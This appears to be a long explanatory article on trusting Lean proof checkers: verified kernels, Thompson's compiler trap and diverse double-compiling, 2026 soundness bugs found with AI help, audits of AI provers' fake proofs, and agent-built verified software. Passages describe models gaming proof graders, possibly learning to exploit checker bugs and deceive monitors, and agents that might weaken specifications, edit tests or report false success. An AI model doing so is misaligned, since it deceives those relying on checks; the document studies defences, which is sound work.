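The theory behind con-leche is familiar to logicians. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that Lean's theory and ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Someone who accepts that set theory can therefore accept a theorem of this kind from Lean without any further assumption.

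Con-leche's theorem is stronger than a statement that the program follows Lean's rules, because it would hold even if those rules had a flaw. A Lean user can add `False` as an axiom, and the official kernel will accept the file because it treats axioms as given. An environment with that axiom has no model, so by the theorem con-leche can't accept it.

### Why the proof covers all inputs at once

A Lean checker spends most of its time simplifying expressions and working out their types. Breitner writes [e] for what an expression e stands for in set theory. If the checker simplifies e to e′, then [e] and [e′] should be equal. If it concludes that e has type t, then [e] should be a member of [t]. For example, simplifying 2 + 3 to 5 is correct because both stand for the number 5. Concluding that 5 has the type of natural numbers is correct because 5 belongs to the set of natural numbers.

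At the end of July, Breitner asked Claude for a *verifying* checker, which would prove these facts in a small built-in set theory at every step of every run. Such a program may contain bugs, but each proof it accepts comes with its own justification. After a few weeks, the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical.

The problem came partly from the extra bookkeeping and partly from working with sets instead of types. The fact that "f applied to a" stands for a member of some set doesn't establish that f is a function or that a is a valid input to it. So before simplifying the expression, the checker had to work out the types of its parts again, just to make the proof possible.

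Con-leche is a *verified* checker. One theorem covers every input, so the program doesn't need to write a proof as it runs. De Moura reports that Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

In late November, con-leche rejected 94 of the Arena's 97 invalid proofs and declined to judge the other three. It accepted 144 of the 150 valid ones and declined six. The consistency theorem allows con-leche to decline any number of proofs, so only tests can show that it is useful. On 20 November, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche had passed a much larger test by accepting the entire proof. Con-leche also confirmed that the five main theorems matched their statements in a separate file.

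### Who checks the checker's proof?

Claude wrote a checker and a proof that the checker is sound. The argument is somewhat circular, because the kernel that accepted the proof is the one whose bugs had prompted the project.

If a programming mistake made con-leche accept a contradiction, con-leche's consistency theorem would be false, and the official kernel would have accepted an invalid proof of it. This would require two faults, one in con-leche and one in the official kernel, and Claude's proof would have to rely on the one in the kernel. That is unlikely to happen by accident. The official kernel's bug from July, for instance, only affected declarations that Lean's normal interface would have refused.

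An author who wanted con-leche to be unsound could arrange both faults. Breitner has seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, but future models might. Rechecking the proof with kernels that other people wrote is a better safeguard. The Arena's tests include a 669-megabyte export of con-leche, presumably with its consistency proof. The official kernel, with the summer's known bugs fixed, accepts it in 3.6 minutes. Nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean also accept it.

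Con-leche accepts the same file in about a minute and a half. Accepting it is not evidence that the checker is sound, because a checker that accepted everything would accept that file too.

| Possible fault | Does con-leche's proof exclude it? |
|---|---|
| A mistake in con-leche's code lets a contradiction through | Yes, if the official kernel was right to accept the proof |
| A flaw in Lean's rules makes a contradiction provable | Yes, for everything con-leche accepts, if the set theory is consistent |
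| Claude made an invalid step in the consistency proof | Yes, unless the step exploits a bug in the official kernel |
| The set theory is inconsistent | No |
| The consistency theorem uses a wrong definition of "model" or "accepts" | No |
| The compiler, the runtime or the processor runs con-leche incorrectly | No |
| A user's theorem doesn't mean what the user thinks | No |

Kernels cannot test whether the definitions are right, no matter how many are used. If Claude had defined "model" so that `False` could stand for a set with a member, the consistency theorem might have been easy to prove, and every kernel would have correctly accepted it, but the theorem would have been worthless. Someone who knows both set theory and Lean has to read the definition of a model and the statement of the theorem, and make sure that "accepts" refers to the program that people actually run. That is far less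 reading than the code and the proof would require.

### The same algorithm in Rust

Con-leche's proof is about Lean code. Running that code also requires Lean's compiler and *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory and does arithmetic on large numbers. Both can have bugs. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test that ran another Lean-verified program 105 million times. The test found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, including one in the runtime.

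Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a language with a separate compiler and runtime. The translation is called *con-ron*. A tool called Aeneas made it possible to prove in Lean that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm:

1. A companion tool, Charon, extracts a simplified form of the program from the Rust code.
2. Aeneas turns this form into mathematical functions in Lean. Each function either returns a value, stops with an error, or never finishes.
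3. A proof in Lean relates these functions to con-leche's, so that con-leche's consistency theorem also applies to con-ron.

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) uses the same tools to verify cryptographic code. In the second step, Aeneas can treat a Rust function as if it only computed a result from its inputs, because Rust's compiler restricts how parts of a program can share memory. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains that the company's engineers rely on Rust for memory safety instead of proving it. Con-ron's trusted core therefore includes Rust's compiler and runtime as well as both translation tools.

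Suppose Lean's arithmetic library multiplied certain 40-digit numbers incorrectly. A kernel checks a statement like x × y = z by doing the multiplication, so con-leche could accept a wrong value of z even though its algorithm is correct. Con-ron does its arithmetic in Rust and would almost certainly get a different answer. De Moura recommends running both because the same mistake is very unlikely to occur in both languages' compilers or runtimes.

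Running con-ron doesn't protect against a wrong definition in con-leche's theorem, because con-ron's proof relies on that theorem. Kernels with a different design are more useful for catching such an error. Lean's command `lake check --paranoid` runs con-leche, con-ron, nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel on the same development. It also runs a copy of the official kernel with a memory allocator that stops the program if its memory becomes corrupted.

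### A compiler that hides its own trap

The faults so far have been accidents, but a compiler can also be malicious in a way that no amount of reading source code will reveal. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his Turing Award lecture, published in 1984. Many compilers are written in the language they compile, so people use the old version of the compiler to build the new one. An attacker can take advantage of this:

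1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that recognizes the source of the login program and secretly adds an extra password when compiling it.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognizes the source of the compiler itself and inserts both additions.
3. The attacker compiles the altered compiler and installs the result.
4. The attacker removes both additions from the source.

The source code is now clean. But whenever someone uses the installed compiler to rebuild the compiler from that source, it puts both additions back, so every version built this way has the same trap.

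An attacker could target a proof checker instead of the login program. The compromised compiler would recognize the kernel's source and make the compiled kernel accept every theorem whose name begins with a certain word. The consistency proof would still be correct, because it concerns the source code. The attack is possible in principle because Lean's compiler is largely written in Lean, and each build starts from code that an earlier version generated.

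### Compiling twice to find the trap

David A. Wheeler's *diverse double-compiling*, from 2005, can detect this attack using a second compiler. Suppose A is the suspect compiler's binary, S is its published source, and T is an unrelated compiler for the same language.

1. Compile S with A. If A came from S in the usual way, the result should be identical to A.
2. Compile S with T, and call the result B. If T is honest, B behaves as S specifies, though its machine code will differ from A's because T translates programs differently.
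3. Compile S with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is a faithful translation of S, then A and B are two translations of the same source, so they should produce the same output when given S as input. A produces a copy of itself and B produces C, so C should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's trap, step 1 still succeeds because A reinserts the trap. But neither B nor S contains the trap, so C doesn't either, and step 4 reveals the difference.

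T can be slow, outdated or even malicious, as long as it doesn't contain a trap that reacts to S. The method also requires the compiler to always produce the same output from the same source. If it records the time in its output, for example, C will differ from A for a harmless reason. A match means that A corresponds to S, but people still have to read S to make sure it contains nothing malicious.

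In his 2009 doctoral thesis, Wheeler formally proved that the method works and applied it to four compilers. These included GCC, a widely used C compiler, and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate trap, which the method detected.

Running both con-leche and con-ron uses the same principle, but compares verdicts instead of compiled code. To get a false theorem past both, an attacker would need a trap in Lean's compiler and another in Rust's, both triggered by the same theorem. The Arena also lists con-agua, a checker written in x86 assembly language. It needs only an assembler, which translates each instruction into machine code and is much simpler than a compiler.

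CakeML's developers avoid the problem in another way, by running their compiler on its own source inside HOL4, where every step is a logical inference. This produces a theorem that a particular string of bytes is the correct compiled form of the compiler. No existing compiler translates the CakeML source, so none can add a trap during that step. An attacker would have to corrupt the ML compiler that built HOL4 so that it alters HOL4's kernel to prove a false theorem about those bytes.

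### Down to the processor

Candle's theorem assumes that the processor carries out each instruction as its formal description specifies. In 2019, researchers on the CakeML project replaced part of this assumption with a proof. They designed a simple processor called Silver and proved that compiled CakeML programs run correctly on its description in Verilog, a language for specifying circuits. Users must still trust the tools that turn Verilog into a physical circuit, and the circuit itself.

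In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions. Repeating a calculation on another Pentium gave the same wrong answer, so detecting a design fault like this requires a different kind of processor. Rerunning the calculation is enough to detect a random fault, such as a stray particle flipping a bit in memory, because the same bit is very unlikely to flip at the same moment in the next run.

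## The record of attacks on proof checkers

In 2026 people began asking AI systems to look for soundness bugs in proof checkers. The task suits a model well because the goal is a proof of `False`, from which every theorem follows, and anyone can confirm a success by running the checker.

In March, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in proof checkers that would let it prove `False`. The model found seven such proofs in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean, and none in Lean's official kernel. Stérin gave the model unequal hints, so the counts don't show which checker is safest. The zero for Lean's official kernel didn't mean it had no bugs, and by July stronger models had found one.

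Most of the Lean bugs involve *metaprograms*, which are programs inside a Lean file that run while Lean processes the file. People use them to add notation or write search procedures. A metaprogram can also send a declaration to the kernel, bypassing the front end that handles ordinary source code.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug of the summer with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel must reject any declaration with a *free variable*, such as an x that no "for every x" introduces, because a free variable refers to nothing. It made this check for definitions and theorems but not for *opaque* constants, whose values later proofs can't look inside. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's note for the release that fixed the bug on 22 July, plays down the danger because an attacker would need a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a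 program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug also got past Lean's recommended defences. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture, which states that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. As of July 2026, nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture.

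On 25 July Ramana Kumar, who had built the HOL4 reflection tool with Fallenstein, published a Lean disproof he had produced with AI assistance. The official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. According to de Moura, Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

The bug concerned *nested* inductive types, in which the type being defined appears inside another type. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person and a list of smaller family trees, one for each child. The kernel generates an auxiliary type for "list of family trees". Some container types take an extra argument that none of their contents mention, and the kernel dropped this argument without checking it when it generated the auxiliary type. An attacker could therefore supply a nonsensical argument and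 use it to derive `False`.

Nanoda did check that argument, but it had an unrelated bug in how it handled *projections*, expressions that take one component out of a structure, such as the x-coordinate of a point. It didn't verify that the projection named the right kind of structure. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the one place that the official kernel didn't check.

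Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that his model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

A comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 post, adds that Kumar used the disproof to publicize a company whose product relies on Candle, the verified checker he helped write, and that anyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could tell it was cheating. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), the public vulnerability record, rates the bug's severity at 6.8 out of 10 and warns that merely building someone else's project or importing a malicious library can trigger it.

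Some Lean users proposed restricting metaprograms to prevent such attacks. De Moura considers this misguided, because an attacker can also write Lean's stored proof files directly or alter the computer's memory. He thinks the kernel has to reject bad declarations wherever they come from.

### The August bug hunt

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel for bugs with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel. Five fix soundness bugs, including those that Hulin and Kumar had exploited, and one fixes a possible soundness bug. Two others fix mistakes with no known effect on soundness, and four add checks. Only two of the five soundness bugs can still be exploited after Lean exports the proof as plain data. One is the Collatz bug, and the other is the kernel's failure to recognize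 that a type might be a proposition.

Selsam reported three more bugs, which he had found with OpenAI's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the fixes, released on 21 August.

One flaw was in a shortcut the kernel used when calculating whether two expressions are equal. The kernel's test never wrongly answers "equal", but it sometimes misses an equality. For example, it may find that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to find that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal. Once it had compared a with b and b with c, all three were in the same group, so it correctly answered that a equals c. But its answer now depended on which comparisons it had already made, and a crafted input exploited this to obtain an induction rule whose statement didn't match its method of calculation. An OpenAI agent used this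 mismatch to build two different proofs of `False`.

Another bug involved *proof irrelevance*, Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same statement are equal. One proof of "a number exists" might use 0 and another 1. If a program could extract the number from a proof, these equal proofs would have to give equal numbers, and 0 would equal 1. The kernel therefore forbids extracting data from proofs, which requires it to test whether a type is a proposition. When the calculation behind this test got stuck, the test returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression, so the kernel allowed the extraction. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too. Lean's developers also had to fix a second copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the kernel.

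The third bug was in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object so that it can free the memory when nothing uses the object. An attacker could make the 32-bit counter overflow, and the runtime would then free an object still in use. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this could lead to a proof of `False` even though the kernel's algorithm was correct. *Who watches the watchers*, by kirancodes, covers a different runtime overflow, found through lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and verified.

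| Bug in the official kernel or runtime | Fixed in 2026 | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque constants | 22 July | Not reported |
| Unchecked argument in a nested type (Collatz) | 28 July | Only in an outdated version |
| Failure to recognize a possible proposition | 10 August | No |
| Answers that depended on earlier questions | 21 August | No |
| Stuck test for propositions | 21 August | Yes |
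| Overflow of the reference counter | 21 August | No |

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) stresses that only deliberately constructed input triggers the three bugs from late August. They matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source, but not to a mathematician who only compiles their own work.

The developers also added checks to guard against undiscovered bugs. The kernel now verifies every induction rule it generates, where it previously assumed the rule was correct. It also refuses to calculate with whole numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, which keeps its arithmetic within a well-tested range. By late November, according to Lean Kernel Arena, the official kernel rejected all 97 invalid test proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. The tests include the Collatz exploit, so the score shows that known attacks no longer work, but not how many unknown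 ones remain.

### Is a second checker worth having?

On 30 July Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, and added that in the Collatz case the second checker had failed too.

Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further bugs that Selsam's system had found. But within three weeks, nanoda accepted the false proof that relied on the stuck test. It still rejected the other August exploits.

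The two claims are compatible because they are about different events. OpenAI's system found the bugs by attacking the official kernel, and nanoda then rejected the resulting proofs, so a user who ran both checkers would have been protected. But nobody seems to have discovered a bug because nanoda disagreed with the kernel about an ordinary proof, and Paulson may be right that this has never happened. For someone who receives a proof from an untrusted model, though, it matters more whether a false proof would get through, and the summer's record supports de Moura on that.

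A second checker also needs less time and memory than Paulson's comparison to a spare car suggests. In Lean Kernel Arena's measurements, nanoda checks Mathlib in 16 minutes using 5.9 gigabytes of memory, about half the time and 60% of the memory that the official kernel needs. People have to keep the second checker up to date, as the Collatz case showed. Lean's public checking website now runs nanoda by default and follows its updates daily.

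### Two checkers in numbers

Suppose invalid proofs arise by accident, and each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in every 1,000. If the checkers' faults are independent, both will accept only one invalid proof in a million.

Now suppose a tenth of each checker's wrong acceptances come from a fault that both share. That fault alone lets 1 in 10,000 invalid proofs past both checkers. Their other faults add 0.0009 × 0.0009, or less than one in a million, which hardly changes the total. The pair therefore accepts about a hundred times as many invalid proofs as two independent checkers would, although each checker is as reliable as before.

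| An invalid proof has to pass | Share that gets through by accident |
|---|---|
| One checker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two independent checkers | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two checkers that share a tenth of their faults | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Three checkers that all have the shared fault | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Two that share the fault and a third that is independent | About 1 in 10,000,000 |

A third checker with the shared fault adds almost nothing, while an independent one makes the group a thousand times better. Checkers can share a fault because one programmer copied another's code, which is why Lean Kernel Arena warns that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation." They can also share one without copying. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a Lean programmer complains that nobody has fully written down Lean's type theory, so in practice it is whatever the kernel accepts.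 Anyone who writes a new checker therefore has to learn some of the rules from the old one and may repeat its mistakes.

If a proof must pass every checker in a group, adding an unsound checker doesn't make the group less sound. The Lean Kernel Arena entry metalean-fast wrongly accepts five of the 97 invalid tests, but adding it to such a group can't cause the group to accept a proof that the others reject. An added checker may, however, reject valid proofs.

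These calculations don't cover an adversary, because they assume that nobody chooses the proof to fool the checkers. Suppose a model needs about 1,000 attempts to find a trick that fools the first checker and another 1,000 to find one that fools the second. It can run each checker separately and learn from each rejection, so the numbers of attempts add instead of multiplying. If the two tricks can be combined, the model needs about 2,000 attempts plus the work of combining them, while fooling both checkers by accident would take about a million.

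An attacker can't always combine the tricks, because the second checker also examines the step that the first wrongly accepted. A missing check is especially easy to combine with other bugs. The official kernel didn't check one argument in Kumar's proof, so an attacker could put anything there that nanoda would wrongly accept. A published bug report can also give an attacker half of such a combination if some users haven't updated the affected checker.

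Adding checkers still makes the search harder, because one file has to fool them all. Breitner counted five checkers in the Arena in February 2026, three of them complete, and by late November the Arena had 36 entries. A verified kernel such as con-leche does more than add another 1,000 attempts, because its proof rules out the programming mistakes that such a search is meant to find.

### Proofs that rest on an extra axiom

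Some false proofs don't depend on a kernel bug. The security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to review Lean's code and found a way to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The theorem is true, but this proof was invalid. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the problem to a function that extracts part of a text. Lean has two versions of this function, a logical definition for use in proofs and fast compiled code for running programs. When the requested part started at an enormous position, far beyond the end of the text, the definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original text.

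Ordinary evaluation in Lean uses a function's definition, while native evaluation takes the compiled code's result as an axiom. Combining their results produced a "proof" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, from which any theorem follows. Lean's editor showed the check marks that normally indicate a finished proof.

The kernel correctly derived the theorem from a false axiom. The Lean Language Reference explains that native evaluation enlarges the trusted core whenever a library replaces a definition with faster code, because soundness then depends on the two being equivalent. Trail of Bits needed only one function for which the two differed. Lean's developers fixed the memory error about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch within five days.

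Listing the false proof's axioms exposes the trick, because the list contains Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth that native evaluation generated. External checkers can't verify the fourth axiom because they have no access to Lean's compiler, so anyone who wants the strictest check has to insist on a proof that doesn't use this axiom.

The same command exposed a problem in an experiment on proof search. Lean users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof step. Lean then accepts the theorem provisionally and records that it depends on an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. Evaluation software for AI provers often checks only that the file compiles and doesn't contain `sorry`. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B model sometimes used a search command that, because of a bug in Lean, left a step unproved without the usual trace.

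Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled in their experiments. They tested three models, each with two methods: writing whole proofs directly, and using a *tree search* that splits a problem into intermediate steps and spends more attempts on promising ones. On PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems, the audit removed many of DeepSeek's apparent successes but none of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B's.

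| Model and method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek, whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek, tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| DeepSeek, tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |
| Goedel, tree search | 32 | 26 | 26 |
| Goedel, tree search | 128 | 36 | 36 |

DeepSeek with tree search would have looked like the best system in the comparison without the audit, but Goedel is clearly ahead at both budgets in the audited results.

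Vamshi and Yang don't blame tree search for the fake proofs, and the audit gives little reason to, although rewarding steps that lead to files that compile might be expected to make cheating worse. At the larger budget, the audit removed 19 proofs from tree search and 8 from the baseline, but these were 43% and 44% of the apparent solutions, so the search increased real and fake proofs by about the same factor. At the smaller budget, the shares were 41% and 31%, based on very few proofs.

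### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

Listing the axioms a proof depends on doesn't reveal a kernel bug. The proof of `False` behind the Collatz disproof depended on none. The next stronger check in the Lean Language Reference is lean4checker, which reads the stored proofs and replays them through the kernel. It catches metaprograms that add an unchecked theorem to the list of accepted ones. But it assumes that the stored files have a valid structure, and an attacker can write malformed ones.

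For a proof that may be malicious, Lean's developers recommend the stricter procedure with a protected theorem statement, which a tool called comparator carries out. Each part of it closes off a different attack:

1. The protected statement, or *challenge file*, is needed because a metaprogram in the submitted file could change what the notation means. The submission might then appear to state the Riemann hypothesis while proving something trivial.
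2. The sandbox is needed because compiling a Lean file can run any program inside it. The user mustn't have compiled the submission on that machine before, since it could have altered the challenge file.
3. Once the tool has exported the proof as plain data, nothing the submitter wrote gets to run.
4. A second kernel, nanoda, guards against a bug in the official one, if the user has enabled it.

The documentation for comparator, hosted by Lean, says that only one of the two kernels needs to be correct when nanoda is enabled. The sandbox must also be secure, and the user mustn't run comparator from an account with administrator rights.

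This procedure would have stopped Hulin's bug, but not Kumar's proof, which passed both kernels until they were updated. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes this and urges users who expect malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda along with Lean. Running all the kernels that Lean has shipped since October makes such a combination of bugs much harder to find.

None of this helps if the challenge file is wrong. A participant on Lean's discussion forum called having an AI write that file "an easy trap". If the same model writes both the challenge and the proof, the comparison only shows that the model's two files are consistent with each other.

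De Moura says the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to the largest proof projects. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, but one recent project has more than 50 million, and some have proposed libraries of over a billion. If memory use grew in proportion to the number of lines, nanoda would need nearly 120 gigabytes for the 50-million-line project. Lean's developers want a more compact export format and a way to recheck only the parts that have changed. Until then, the largest AI-written proofs will be the hardest to check with several kernels.

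### Does checking only move trust?

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have doubted formal verification since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and using its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they take Lean's problems over the summer as confirmation. They argue that anyone who accepts a machine-checked proof has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath, so checking "merely shifts the trust bottleneck" to software that AI systems have already broken. They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one undetected contradiction in a shared library makes every statement provable.

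The paper is right that some trust always remains and that Lean's home page goes too far in promising "absolute correctness". But it also lists the reasoning of the model that found the proof among the things a reader must trust, and a checker makes that trust unnecessary. The paper blames the Collatz failure on blind spots that nanoda shared with the official kernel, whereas de Moura's account describes two unrelated bugs. The stuck test from August, which fooled both kernels, better supports the paper's argument.

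Moving trust to a checker can also be worthwhile in itself, because people can concentrate on one program instead of judging every long proof separately. What they learn from judging one proof rarely helps with the next, but a repair to the checker applies to every proof. Lean stores its proofs, so the developers can recheck them after fixing a bug. The Lean Kernel Arena results show that the repaired official kernel still accepts all of Mathlib, so the library didn't depend on any of the bugs fixed over the summer. A hidden contradiction in a library would be a disaster only until someone fixed the kernel and rechecked the library, at least if nobody had acted on a false theorem in the meantime.

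DeMillo and Lipton's deeper objection is that a proof nobody can read doesn't help people understand mathematics. A sound checker doesn't resolve that objection, because it shows only that the theorem follows from the axioms.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two programmers, who give only their first names, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to find. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement.

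Max argues that models can learn in training to use any exploitable bug in the checker, because companies reward them for proofs that Lean accepts and models trained on rewards tend to find ways to cheat. A model that learns to deceive both a kernel and the company's monitoring systems may be good at deceiving people too. Max also points out that outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's models found all their Lean bugs because someone asked them to, or found some while cheating in training.

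Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more bugs and more cheating models, but he thinks people will notice quickly. An attack on the kernel has to pass through the exported file, which contains only data, and experts can examine that file with any tools they like. The malformed declaration in the Collatz proof, for instance, causes an error as soon as someone writes it as ordinary Lean source code. He is less sure about very large proofs, where a small exploit could go unnoticed among 100 million lines, and he admits that his analysis mostly doesn't cover misleading theorem statements.

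## Case reports of software that AI wrote and verified

A false result can pass as checked even when the kernel has no soundness bug. In several software projects from 2026, AI agents wrote both the code and its proofs, and most of the problems came from the parts around the proof: the specification, the code that reads input and prints the verdict, and the tools that stop an agent from weakening the test.

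Philipp gives the most detailed account. In this project at the German security company secunet, agents wrote every theory, proof and line of code, including the LRAT checker mentioned earlier. Nearly all the agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the proofs or the code.

Philipp assumed that any agent might make mistakes or cheat to get a passing verdict. An agent could weaken a specification until almost anything satisfied it, insert a command that makes the verifier skip a proof, edit the tests, or report a success that never happened. Four rules guard against this:

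1. Once a person and several reviewing agents have approved a specification, the system freezes it, and the agents that implement it can't edit it. An agent that finds it unworkable can report the problem but can't fix it.
2. Nearly every certificate format has two checkers. One is a slow reference checker that Isabelle generates from a proved theory. The other is a fast program in the language Rust, which other agents wrote and proved correct with a verifier called Verus.
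3. A *trust manifest* lists everything that people still have to trust, such as skipped proofs and unproved input readers. A separate tool reports an error if the code contains a skipped proof that isn't on the list.
4. An agent's evidence about its own work doesn't count. A different agent rebuilds everything from scratch and reruns the tests.

When a user runs both checkers, a false certificate has to pass both to be accepted. The checkers aren't fully independent, because the agents who wrote the fast checkers had read the Isabelle theories. Verus also can't read Isabelle's definitions, so the agents copied them line by line into Verus. Reviews and tests support the claim that the copies match the originals, but nobody has proved it.

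### Certifying the solver behind the checkers

Verus translates a program and its specification into queries for z3, a solver for formulas that can include numbers, and relies on the results without checking proofs of them. For example, if a function returns the larger of a and b, its result r is a when a > b. To establish that r is not smaller than b in this case, Verus uses z3 to check whether a > b, r = a and r < b can all hold. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable", Verus accepts the claim. A wrong result could make Verus accept a faulty program, and researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs in z3.

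The agents therefore changed z3 so that it writes a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" result. In this example, the certificate would list a > b, r = a and b > r as the conditions to add up. The sum is a + r + b > b + a + r, which can't be true because both sides are the same. The checker only has to add the conditions that z3 found.

Philipp's agents collected 3,726 of these questions from 20 Rust packages, three of which were the fast checkers themselves. Both checkers for z3's certificates accepted 3,710 of the answers. A third checker, built only in Isabelle, accepted the answers to the other 16 questions, which involved fixed-length binary numbers. All this took about as long as Verus had needed to verify the packages.

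The reference checker had to accept each of the 3,710 answers that the fast checker's correctness proof depends on, and Isabelle's kernel checked the reference checker's soundness proof without using z3. As with con-leche, the argument looks circular because the fast checker also helps to certify those answers, but the reference checker's acceptance means the proof doesn't depend on the fast checker being correct.

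The perfect score doesn't predict how well the method would work on other people's code. The agents designed the certificate format around these packages, and the 17 that weren't checkers were small examples from a tutorial or test programs that an agent wrote. The method returns "not certified" for questions about text strings, for example.

A certificate also can't establish that the query Verus sends to z3 represents the program correctly. Verus translates a program in several stages, and the agents built a *validator* that repeats the last stage and compares the result with what z3 received. Nothing checks the earlier stages, known as the front end. Philipp knows of three bugs there that let an ordinary Rust package pass with a false claim. In these cases z3's result is correct for the query it received, so neither the certificate nor the validator detects the error. The fast checkers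 don't use the features involved.

### What stayed in the core

The table combines Philipp's list of trusted parts with the line counts in the manifest. Someone who uses Verus in the ordinary way also has to trust z3 and the whole translation.

| Part | Still trusted? | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | Yes | 2,546 |
| Copies of the specifications in Verus | Yes | 2,538 |
| Input readers and main programs of the reference checkers | Yes | 5,649 |
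| Unproved input reader of one fast checker | Yes | 1,659 |
| Input and output code of the fast checkers, including the printed verdict | Yes | 1,150 |
| Tools that protect specifications and look for skipped proofs | Yes | 1,357 |
| Isabelle's kernel and code generator | Yes | Not counted |
| Compilers and the Rust standard library | Yes | Not counted |
| Verus's front end and standard library | Yes | Not counted |
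| The program that prepares answer-set problems for the solver | Yes | Not counted |
| z3 and two other solvers | No, for certified answers | |
| Verus's last translation stage | No, if the validator accepts | |
| Certificates and the programs that add hints to them | No | |
| The agents' proved code, their tests and their reports | No | |

The counted parts add up to about 14,900 lines. The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust for the checkers, so most of their work is outside the core. A person has to read the first two rows, which total 5,084 lines. For LRAT alone, the Isabelle specification is 26 lines.

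No person has read the trusted input readers, which agents also wrote. Most have a second implementation to compare them with, but the reader for binary and floating-point numbers doesn't. When a reviewer planted 18 mistakes in it, the agents' tests missed 15. Three of the 15 could have let a false result through, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18.

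Even when a proof checker's logic is correct, a bug in the code that reads its input can make it accept a false proof. Philipp's tests found an example in drat-trim, a widely used checker for SAT certificates. The formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, with the second condition written as `-010`. Because drat-trim treats a number with a leading zero as base eight, it reads 010 as 8. The formula then appears to require variable 8 to be both true and false, so drat-trim accepts a one-line proof that it is unsatisfiable.

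Sundance, a new solver, makes a similar mistake before it writes the proof. Suppose a file assumes x = 1, withdraws that assumption, and then assumes x = 2. Sundance ignores the withdrawal and writes a valid proof that x can't be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepts the proof, but the proof is for a different problem from the one in the file. The checkers for z3's certificates avoid this by reading the original problem directly.

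### What the agents' own tests missed

The validator depends on a formal definition of what Verus's intermediate language means. This definition went through six reviews before Philipp froze it. Four of them found faults, each time after the validator had reported complete success.

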